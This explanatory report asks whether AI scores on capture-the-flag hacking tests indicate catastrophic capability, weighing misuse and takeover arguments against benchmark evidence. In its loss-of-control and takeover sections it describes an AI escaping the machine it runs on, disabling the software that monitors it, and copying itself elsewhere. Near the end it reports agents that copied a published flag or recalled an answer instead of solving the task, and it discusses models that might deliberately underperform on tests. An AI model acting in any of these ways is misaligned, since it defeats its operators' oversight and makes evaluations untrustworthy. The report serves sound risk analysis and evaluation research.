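# Whether superhuman AI performance on hacking tasks is a route to catastrophic capability

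## What hacking tests measure and what is being inferred from them

Hacking tests measure how well a person or an AI system can break into computers, using practice targets that the test-maker owns. People have long run such tests as contests. Since about 2023, AI developers and governments have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model gets tools for typing commands into a computer and reading the output, and a model with such tools is called an agent. The best agents now solve almost every puzzle in some public collections. Some people see this as a warning of catastrophe and others as a milestone in a game. Much of the disagreement is about how much anyone can infer about real-world events from puzzle scores.

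### Capture-the-flag tasks

The standard puzzle in hacking tests is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag, from a target prepared for the purpose. In an invented example, a contest organiser builds a website for an imaginary village library. Members who log in can see the books they have borrowed on a page whose address ends in their membership number, but the site never checks that the number belongs to the person asking. A player who logs in as member 12 and changes the 12 to a 1 sees the librarian's list, where the organiser has hidden the flag. The player then submits the flag to score the points.

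*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls this the "Jeopardy" format and found it to be the most common. Players attempt artificial, stand-alone challenges in more or less any order. Some involve websites like the library's, while others involve breaking codes, working out what a compiled program does, or recovering information from a damaged file. In the other main format, attack-defence, teams compete to seize and hold a set of machines.

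The Jeopardy format suits AI testing because a computer can grade the task by checking whether one string matches another, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The drawback is that an agent that got nine-tenths of the way receives the same mark as one that never started, unless somebody goes through the logs.

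The library player had an easier task than a real intruder, who would have had to pick the library out of thousands of possible victims and find out which machines it owned. The player also knew that a flaw existed and that exploiting it would lead to a reward, whereas an intruder may spend a week on a system that has no way in and never learn that. Nobody was watching for odd behaviour, and the game stopped at the flag, so the player never had to do anything with the librarian's account. Ghanem similarly complains, from experience, that the typical CTF task runs on a few small Linux machines that are all visible to one another, with few false trails, little need for scouting and hardly ever any monitoring.

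Ghanem attributes most of this to habit and thinks test-makers could fix each fault while keeping the format. One attempt, the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), has 15 challenges that span a standard industry catalogue of attackers' techniques, including evading defences and carrying data out of a network. But each challenge is still self-contained and ends in a flag.

### From a flaw to an attack

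The missing check on the library's site is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. The altered address is an exploit, a working means of using the vulnerability. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of teaching definitions, makes the same distinction. It matters for AI because a system that reports many flaws may be able to exploit only a few of them.

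A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains that once the vulnerability becomes public, people call it an n-day or one-day vulnerability. Owners can usually protect themselves against those by installing an update. The library's flaw fits neither description well. It was new to the player, but the organiser planted it for someone to find, whereas there is no guarantee that real software contains a flaw that can be found.

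A break-in usually takes more than one exploit. The attack chain is the whole sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's final aim. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker learns about the target (reconnaissance), prepares a tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and sets it off (exploitation). The attacker then secures lasting access (installation), controls the tool remotely (command and control) and carries out the intended theft or sabotage (actions on objectives). The library puzzle is almost all exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI evaluations in general also leaned towards exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access once gained.

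A foothold is access to a machine inside a network, from which an attacker tries to get further into the network. A hardened target is a system with strong, current security controls.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which someone can safely attempt a whole attack chain. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges as places for people to train and for companies to test products. AI evaluators adopted them gradually. In 2023 many tests still consisted of questions and answers, which turned out to be a poor measure of practical skill. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) cites a cryptography benchmark on which the best model beat the best human expert on multiple-choice questions, 97.8% to 94.1%, but scored only 55.3% on practical tasks, where the experts averaged 81.2%. Models have improved since then.

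CTF tasks came next, and then ranges. By April 2026 AISI was using a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and by December it was using a hardened one whose designers had deliberately included no attack route. The security company Irregular now also tests models on real software and hardware, as its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes.

### What "superhuman" and "narrow" mean

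Strictly, a superhuman system is better than the best human specialists at the same task under comparable conditions. Looser uses conflate several advantages. A system may be faster or cheaper than an expert, competent in cryptography, web security and forensics when most people master only one, or skilled enough to solve problems no specialist can. Software that does a mediocre hacker's work a thousand times a night is superhuman only in speed.

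AI could still do harm just by making attacks faster and cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They argue that the primary risk is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and such expenses have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If the price falls far enough, others can afford them, even if the AI never does anything a good human specialist could not.

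An AI's ranking can depend heavily on which teams it is compared with. Shapira, a security researcher who plays in CTF contests, examines the standings of a March 2025 contest between AI agents and people. The best agent came 20th of 403 registered teams, in the top 5%. But 245 of those teams solved no challenges, and among the 158 that solved at least one, the same agent was in roughly the top 13%. At another contest in 2026, an AI entry solved all 52 challenges and placed first among 688 teams. Shapira points out that 15 other teams also solved them all, and that the AI ranked first only because of how ties were ordered. Since all 16 teams had the maximum score, the result can't show that the AI was better than the other 15.

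Scores also depend on the test conditions. The 2026 winner ran several models on each challenge in parallel and pooled their findings. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the tools, prompts, time and computing budget they use to draw out a model's abilities, and a generous budget can turn a middling score into a very good one. A claim that a model is "superhuman at hacking" therefore means little unless it specifies which people the model was compared with, on which task and with what budget.

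"Narrow" means confined to one domain, and people apply the word to a skill, to a system that has only that skill, and to the training that produced it. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seven computer systems compete to find flaws in unfamiliar software, attack one another and repair their own programs without human help. Those systems were narrow in all three senses. A language model that solves CTF tasks can also draft a contract or explain a poem, so it is not a narrow system even if hacking is a narrow skill.

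### Three claims about what a high score means

People who say that AI hacking scores are alarming may have any of three claims in mind.

The misuse claim is that people could use an AI's hacking skill to cause a catastrophe. A criminal group or a government would choose the aim and the target, and the AI would do some or all of the work.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. According to the loss-of-control claim, hacking skill would give an AI that acts against its operators the means to succeed. An AI that can break into computers might get out of the one it runs on, disable the software that monitors it, or copy itself elsewhere. The *3CB* paper lists that last possibility, "self-exfiltration", as a risk separate from autonomous attacks. The claim is only about means, and hacking tests do not measure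 whether an AI would ever act in this way.

Under the indicator claim, a high hacking score means that a system is probably very capable at other things too, and the danger may come from those. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting a strong correlation between models' general reasoning ability and their success on CTF tasks. But DARPA's machines in 2016 hacked quite well with no general ability, so the inference depends on how a system acquired its skill. The indicator claim could be true even if no cyberattack ever killed anyone. If somebody built a devastating hacking machine that could do nothing else, the misuse claim could be true and the indicator claim false.

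### The links from a score to a catastrophe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This report uses "catastrophic" for harm on that scale. Many writers use the word for smaller harms. In its discussion of catastrophic risk, the *3CB* paper cites power cuts in Ukraine, a malware attack that cost more than $1.8 billion, and thefts of intellectual property that cost the United States hundreds of billions. Only the thefts come near OpenAI's threshold, and only when their losses are added together over time.

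The misuse claim rests on four assumptions: that a capture-the-flag (CTF) score reflects real skill, that the skill extends to a full attack, that the attack would work against defended systems, and that the intrusion would lead to mass harm.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's skill. It is too high if the solutions were in the model's training data or if developers tuned the agent to the puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent that won CTF contests, but cautions that the wins do not guarantee equal effectiveness in the real world and criticizes researchers for pursuing flag counts until their agents excelled at "gaming evaluations". A score is too low if evaluators did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities or if the model refused to take part. Evaluators therefore often test models with safeguards off, meaning without the refusals and filters that limit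 hacking help in the public version.

An agent with the individual skills may still fail at a full attack because real operations are long. AISI's April 2026 report on an Anthropic model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says that even expert-level CTF tasks test skills only in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says one operation takes an expert weeks or months. Small failure rates compound over a chain. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others and with no retries, will finish a 32-step chain about 19% of the time. Allowing one retry at every step raises this to about 92%.

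A good defender denies an attacker retries. AISI's April ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model could fail as often as its budget allowed. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* urges evaluators to go beyond CTF tasks and passive targets and include active defenders in their tests. The December range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security controls but still no active defenders.

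OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for a model that can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't cover what an intruder could do after breaking in.

Taking over a computer system can cause mass harm only if many people depend on something it runs, and the damage spreads or lasts beyond what its operators can handle by restoring backups or working by hand. CTF tasks do not measure any of this, so anyone who calculates risk from CTF scores has to make assumptions about it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does so openly. Its initial models use results on either 40 CTF tasks or 40 real vulnerabilities to estimate how much AI helps at every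 stage of an attack, and the paper acknowledges that neither set is directly relevant to some of those stages. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious and says that such benchmarks share no common scale and do not estimate how likely a real incident is.

The loss-of-control claim needs the same links, but the circumstances differ. An AI that acts against its operators already runs on their machines, so it starts with a foothold. But it has to beat its operators' defences, some of which may exist specifically to watch it, so a single failed attempt that somebody notices could be its last. It also has to manage every step alone or find people who will help, whereas a criminal gang can choose targets and move stolen money itself if its AI does those things poorly.

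## The arguments for and against, before the evidence

People worried about AI hacking well before any AI could do much of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted hacking among the most important abilities of a future AI, and others have since asked how few other abilities such an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Many skeptics accept that AI may become very good at hacking, but doubt that breaking into computers would let an attacker do as much as Bostrom thought.

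### Hacking as a "superpower"

Bostrom considers which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, lists six of these "superpowers" in *Superintelligence 8* (2014): improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, or to escape human control. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for hacking runs roughly as follows:

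1. An AI could become better at hacking than everyone else put together.
2. With that much skill it could steal money, computers and control of infrastructure, and its operators could not confine it.
3. It could use what it stole to make up for the abilities it lacked.
4. Therefore hacking skill could give an AI strategic power, enough to get its way against organised opposition.

By Bostrom's own standard, as Grace summarizes it, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, which is far more than beating the best human specialists. An AI could win every capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in the world and still be weaker than all the world's security teams combined, using their own AI tools. Even a perfect score on today's tests would therefore not settle whether the first premise is true.

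Nobody knows how much better than people AI can get at hacking. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some tasks leave no room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. Hacking is a contest, and she expects more room in contests, where being better than the opponent always helps, although an opponent who also improves can cancel out the gains.

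The third premise is weaker. Bostrom's example is an AI that uses its skill at AI research to give itself social skills. Hacking doesn't produce other abilities as directly. An AI that stole money by hacking could hire a strategist, but it would still have to tell a good strategist from a bad one.

Bostrom's main scenario avoids this problem because the AI is good at much more than hacking. It improves itself until it has perhaps all six superpowers, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, escapes if it has to, and only then acts openly. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs the argument formally. One premise is that the AI has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth, including people, under its control. Hacking ability is a reason to believe the AI has the cognitive means, but the claim that it has the physical means needs separate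 support.

Bostrom thinks that a wise singleton, his term for an agent that is patient, internally coordinated and without opponents, could take over much of the accessible universe with strength in only a few narrow areas. Hacking is different because most of its difficulty comes from opponents.

Grace quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that greater intelligence must bring greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans vastly more powerful than other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and wondered whether a supercomputer might stand to people as an elephant does to a mouse. This is a good objection to the general claim that a cleverer AI must be more powerful. It has less force against hacking, because a hacker who gets into a bank's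 systems has gained a definite kind of power.

### One crucial capability

Kaj Sotala argued in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that people who worry only about superintelligence could miss a "dumb" AI that had the abilities needed to take over the world and no others. He called these abilities "crucial capabilities" and gave social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates.

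The following year he applied the idea to hacking, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Another contributor to the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) had described an AI that breaks into somebody else's computing centre, expands onto the machines there, and uses the extra capacity to break into better-protected centres. The argument was that this would make danger arrive suddenly:

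1. Stolen computing power makes an AI better at hacking.
2. Below some level of skill, defenders catch the AI before it has gained much.
3. Above that level, each break-in makes the next one easier.
4. Therefore a small improvement in hacking could turn an AI that defenders can handle into one that they can't.

Sotala replied that enough hacking ability for an attempt to "snowball into a world takeover" would be one of his crucial capabilities. That is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that any AI could hack that well. Sotala says that the level an AI would need depends heavily on the world's defences.

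The first premise has some support. Extra computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself and make more attempts, and the winning entry in the 2026 contest that Shapira examined ran several models on every challenge in parallel. But for the process to snowball, the gain from each stolen data centre has to be large enough to overcome the stronger security of the next. More attempts also give people more chances to notice.

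Contributors to the same thread raised two further doubts. The first was that weaker AIs would probably attack the easy targets first, leaving fewer for a stronger AI. That seems right if owners fix their systems after an attack, but less so if they leave old flaws unrepaired, as many do. The second was whether an AI could take a second centre before the owners of the first found it and shut it down. A third contributor pointed out that some AIs might be much less cautious than people. Reckless ones would fail early and give everyone a warning, but they might also take risks that endanger the whole world.

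Sotala also set a lower threshold for danger. He defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to threaten a catastrophe of ten million or more deaths, whether or not the AI ended up in charge. An AI might act even when its chances were poor if it expected a rival AI to move first. His position is harder to refute than Bostrom's because it doesn't depend on an AI being able to hold on to power.

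### What computers control

A simpler argument, without the takeover story, starts from the fact that computers already hold records of who owns what, carry orders from managers to staff, and run machinery. If an AI can break into them, it can do many of the things their owners can do. It can also copy itself onto some of the machines, so unlike a human thief, an AI that steals a computing centre may end up with a thousand copies of itself that can steal more.

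In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI of merely human ability could defeat humanity if its copies quickly came to rival human civilization in population and resources. He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most readers would find such a population alarming even if none of its members were geniuses. An AI could get the computers to run that many copies by hacking, but it could also earn the money to rent them.

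The number of targets worth hacking is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

An AI need not seek power for its hacking to lead to catastrophe. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concerns systems that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. The paper treats losing control of such an agent as a credible path to catastrophe. A military agent of this kind is the most plausible case of a fairly narrow hacking system causing a loss of control, since its makers would have given it a hostile aim and access to targets. The paper also recommends investing in "analogue redundancy", meaning backup equipment that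 works without computers, which limits the damage hacking can do.

### Digital access is not physical power

The best-known objection rests on that limit. Its premises are that the worst catastrophes require someone to make, move or destroy physical things, that people operate and repair most of the equipment for doing so, and that those people can cut off a computer that misbehaves. If so, an AI with perfect hacking skill could cause a great deal of disruption but not the worst catastrophes.

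The sharpest version of the argument, from the research group AI Impacts, is that AI systems need electricity from power plants that people run, so an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself. Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a similar case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), which draws on an analysis of how AI might cause human extinction. He found no scenario that could happen by accident, and thought each would be immensely challenging to carry out. The AI would have to adopt extinction as its aim, gain control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch control or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and survive without people to maintain it. Hacking could help the AI control physical systems and hide its actions, but it would help little with persuasion and almost not at all with survival.

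People who expect AI takeover reply that an AI doesn't need hands if it can pay, trick or threaten people who have them, and that hacking is a way to get the money. They add that the AI might get machines to do the work. A RAND paper on robotics warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

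In one online debate about the power supply, a sceptic argued that the grid would fail within days or weeks of a takeover and that the AI would fail with it. His opponent asked him to imagine a brilliant AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots that could scavenge for more chips and panels. The sceptic conceded that an AI that didn't need the grid could rebuild industry, slowly and painfully. But rebuilding industry from scrap would require superb engineering skill and very little hacking.

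The best reply is that extinction is the wrong test, because an attacker could cross OpenAI's threshold for severe harm without surviving the result, let alone governing afterwards. A government or criminal group that uses an AI to attack a power grid has its own generators and people to do physical work. So the objection seriously weakens the idea that hacking alone could let an AI rule the world, but it does much less to weaken the claim that people could misuse hacking skill to cause a catastrophe. It still counts somewhat against that claim, because crews who can restart equipment by hand can limit how long the harm lasts, and no single cyberattack so far has done enough harm to meet OpenAI's threshold.

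### Strategy as a separate skill

Bostrom lists hacking and strategizing separately, which suggests an objection to treating hacking skill as enough for catastrophic capability. An intruder also has to decide which systems are worth taking, when to stay quiet, whom to trust and when to give up. An AI could be brilliant at breaking into systems and still be hopeless at these decisions.

One reason to expect such a gap is that a computer can grade CTF tasks, so developers can train and test a model on thousands of them, while nobody can check so easily whether a six-month plan was wise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that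 leading AI agents produced. This is only indirect evidence about hacking, because writing a research paper is very different from running a cyber campaign, but both require judgement over a long stretch of work with no easily checked answer at the end.

Grace adds that skill of any kind may matter less than an AI's place in society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and built, and from the money, rights and relationships that let him use it. A new AI might have read everything people have written and still have no bank account, no allies and no right to give orders. Large projects also take a lot of labour. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the help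 of John von Neumann, one of the great minds of the century.

Grace allows an exception for work in which results depend on a few exceptional individuals. If no person can solve a mathematical problem, humanity can't either, so the first AI to solve it has overtaken everyone at once. Finding a flaw in widely used software may be such work, since one finder is enough. A long campaign against many defended organisations looks more like the Manhattan Project, which needed many people working together. An AI might therefore overtake all of humanity at finding flaws but remain an ordinary participant in everything that follows.

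The obvious reply for misuse is that people can supply the strategy. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no strategic judgement, and the governments behind it did the planning. For an AI acting alone, the reply has to be that hacking skill comes with strategic ability. A language model that can hack can also discuss military history and draft a business plan, so its abilities at least extend beyond hacking. Many low-effort attempts can also make up for poor judgement, as long as failure has only minor consequences. An AI that has to evade its own operators can't count on that, so the objection remains strong in its case.

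### The pace of organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a more general reason to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. They argue that new technology changes society mainly when organisations change how they work, which happens at a human pace however good the technology is. A leap in AI ability therefore doesn't produce an equally sudden leap in effects, and there is time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

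The argument gives two reasons to worry less about hacking. First, a power company that is slow to let AI into its control room is also slow to create new ways for attackers to get in. Second, attackers are organisations too and face similar limits. A gang that can suddenly break into a hundred companies a day still has to negotiate a hundred ransoms and launder the money.

But much of the delay comes from regulation, professional norms and fear of liability, which constrain victims far more than attackers. A hospital may need weeks of testing before it can update a scanner's software, while a gang trying to break into the scanner needs nobody's approval. Slow organisations therefore give fast attackers more time. Pendleton and colleagues also dispute the reassuring part of the premise, because they see infrastructure operators adopting AI faster than they can make it safe.

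Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument works well against predictions that superintelligence will remake society overnight, because that would take the cooperation of many people. It applies less well to a single destructive attack, which doesn't need its victims to adopt anything.

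### How much a test result should change anyone's mind

Arguments like these lead people to different starting opinions about how dangerous a new model is likely to be. How much a test result should change those opinions depends on how often dangerous models pass the test and how often harmless ones do.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Of 1,000 new models, 100 are dangerous, meaning that they could cause a catastrophe, so before any test a given model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A hacking test is passed by 95 of the 100 dangerous models. If the test is easy and 60% of the 900 harmless models (540) also pass, then 95 of the 635 models that pass are dangerous, and passing raises the estimate from 10% to only about 15%. If the test is more selective and only 5% of the harmless models (45) pass, then 95 of the 140 models that pass are dangerous, and the estimate rises to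 about 68%.

| Invented example, 1,000 models | Easy test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass (of 100) | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless models that pass (of 900) | 540 | 45 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 15% | 68% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, here 1 to 9, by the ratio of the two pass rates. That ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, for the easy test and 95/5, or 19, for the selective one.

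Failure on the easy test is much more informative than success. Only 5 dangerous models fail, compared with 360 harmless ones, so failure lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.4%. Someone who dismisses high CTF scores because harmless models also get them can therefore consistently be reassured by a low score.

The reassurance from a failure on the easy test depends on dangerous models really passing 95% of the time. If some of them deliberately did badly, so that only 60% passed, the models that failed would include 40 dangerous and 360 harmless ones, and the estimate would still be 10%. The reassurance also disappears as models improve, because once 95% of harmless models pass too, neither a pass nor a failure changes the estimate.

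It would also be a mistake to treat every puzzle as independent evidence. Suppose passing one easy test justifies raising the estimate from 10% to 15%. Ten passes, treated as independent, would raise it to about 92%. But if all ten puzzles require the same skill, they are close to one test repeated ten times, and the right estimate might be hardly more than 15%.

A person's starting estimate matters a lot even when the test is good. After a pass on the selective test, someone who began at 1% should move to about 16%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 95%. They could agree about the test and still disagree about whether to release the model. Most of the dispute over Bostrom's superpowers and physical power is about the starting estimate.

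### Links that strengthen together

A common way to get a first estimate is to break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The misuse claim has four steps: real skill, a full attack, success against defended systems, and mass harm. If someone gives each step a 30% chance, again an invented figure, the product is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, which looks reassuringly small.

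Multiplying the chances is valid only if the links are independent, and some of them probably aren't. An improvement in general ability could make a model better at solving new puzzles, keeping track of a long operation and getting past defences. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the next generation of models brings such an improvement, and that each link has a 90% chance of holding with it and a 10% chance without it. Each link's overall chance is still 30%. But the chance that all four hold is now about 16%, some twenty times the 0.8% that multiplication gives, and almost all of it comes from the case where the improvement happens.

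Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. The error is to estimate each link as though the others provided no information about it. In the example, the first link has a 30% chance. If it holds, the improvement has probably happened, so the chance of the second link rises to 70%. The third and fourth then come to about 87% and 90%, and the product is 16% again.

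Twenty times the naive figure is probably too high, because the last link, mass harm, depends mainly on the world outside the AI. Whether a break-in at a water company kills anyone depends more on the company's pumps, staff and manual controls than on how clever the intruder is. If the first three links depend on general ability as before and mass harm keeps an independent 30% chance, the total is about 5.5%, still nearly seven times the naive figure. The defence link might not strengthen either, if defenders gain as much from better AI as attackers do.

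Extrapolating from slow progress is also risky if the links strengthen together. If a model goes from a 10% to a 90% chance on one link while the other three stay at 10%, the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. If it improves that much on all four, the chance rises to about 66%. So the cause of a high hacking score matters a great deal. Practice at hacking might strengthen only the first link or two, whereas a general improvement could strengthen most of the chain.

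## How AI systems score on capture-the-flag tasks, and what the scores leave out

The best AI systems now solve nearly every task in the older public collections of capture-the-flag puzzles. On three newer tests built from flaws in real software, a single model has scored 39%, 42% and 100%. This spread reflects differences between the tests as much as the model's ability.

### Cybench and the expert tier

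Cybench, published in 2024, is a collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. The tasks include breaking codes, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Cybench includes the fastest human team's time on each task, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes.

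In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it was given, in all ten attempts at each. The company ran 35 of the 40 tasks and omitted the rest because of limits in its testing setup. It concluded that Cybench no longer gave enough information about leading models, and said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all.

The UK's AISI has its own CTF tasks in four tiers, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks, and BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* adds that no model had solved any of them before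 April 2025. "Expert" describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the 73% doesn't show that the model is better than a human expert, who might score 50% or 95% with the same tasks and tools.

The Cybench benchmark is now saturated, meaning that leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can saturate below 100%, since a faulty task may be impossible to pass. Anthropic also found that its own graders had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its new figures for older models may not match the ones it had published before.

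Saturated tests have already led some observers to underestimate Mythos Preview. They saw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and scores on many of the tests were already near the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

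### Contests against people

A live contest compares AI systems with people, which a benchmark often doesn't, and its organisers usually write new tasks whose answers haven't been published. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, ran the March 2025 contest in which the best agent came 20th of 403 registered teams. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 tasks, all in cryptography and reverse engineering, which an agent could work on without contacting another machine. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19.

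Later that month Palisade entered AI teams in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest run by the training company Hack The Box. About 8,000 teams took part, and the best AI team finished in the top 10%. Many of the contest's tasks required interacting with outside machines, and few of the AI agents had the software to do this well.

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, in November 2025, had a separate track for AI agents. The agent described in the *Cybersecurity AI* paper captured 41 of the 45 flags and won the top prize of $50,000. It competed for the prize against other agents, so the win is poor evidence that it could beat the best human players.

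None of these results is superhuman in the strict sense. Neither is a perfect score on Cybench, because at least one human team had already solved each task in it. But a perfect score does show unusual breadth. The fastest team at a cryptography task was often not the fastest at a web task, and a model that solves every task does work that normally takes several specialists.

The case that AI performance is superhuman is much stronger on price. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran GPT-5.5 three times through a 39-task version of Cybench for a total of $42.47, or $1.16 for each task solved, which is less than any professional would charge to start one.

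In 2026 competitors complained that AI had broken the open CTF format, in which anyone can enter online and use any tools. When many teams solve every challenge, as 16 teams did in a 2026 contest with 52 challenges, speed decides their order, and speed depends partly on how many copies of a model a team can pay to run at once. A beginner with a good agent can finish above a specialist who works alone, and the scoreboard doesn't show whether a rank came from the competitor's skill or the agent's.

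The complaint also matters for measuring AI systems. In 2025, observers could fairly safely assume that most entrants were people working mainly without AI. If many of the "human" teams in an open contest now use AI, an AI entry's rank compares it partly with other AI systems. Organisers would have to supervise the human players to restore the earlier comparison.

### How the agent got the flag

A correct flag shows only that the agent had the right string. The agent might have broken into the target, found the flag in a file that anybody could read, remembered it from training, or copied it from a published solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart by examining agents' logs. It covers 1,435 attempts by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 240 challenges from Cybench and three similar collections.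 Each attempt had a spending limit of $3.

The program turned each log into an ordered list of what the agent did and what it saw in response, and labelled each step with a phase of a standard security test, from scouting to exploitation. It then looked for the first time the agent actually exploited the target and the first time the flag appeared. It counted a flag as the result of an attack only if the exploitation came first and the flag then came from the target.

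Deciding whether an action was exploitation takes judgement, so two AI models from rival companies judged this separately. People ruled on all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in a model's reasoning. Security researchers also re-judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with the program on 93.5% of the solves it had called genuine and 86.7% of those where it had found no exploit.

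The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Attacks on the targets produced 72.9% of them. The agents worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, without running anything that revealed the flag, and a human reviewer confirmed the reasoning. The remaining 16.2% were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning.

The 10.9% probably deserve credit, since a person who solves a cipher in their head has still solved it. Most of the unsupported flags resulted from flaws in the challenges. In 151 cases the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and only 17 involved recalling the answer or looking it up. An intruder who finds a password on an open page has also gained access, but the challenges were meant to test something harder.

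Counting only flags that came from an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking considerably. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31% of those recovered. Mythos Preview wasn't among the six models, so it is unclear how much its perfect Cybench score would fall under the same correction.

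Milner and colleagues describe two of the failures in detail. In one, a DeepSeek model repeatedly failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, then declared the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the organisers' public solution and copied the flag. Both models clearly scored without showing the skill being tested. But neither could reach its target, and an agent with a working target might not have looked for a shortcut. Some of the 16.2% may therefore reflect faults in the study's setup.

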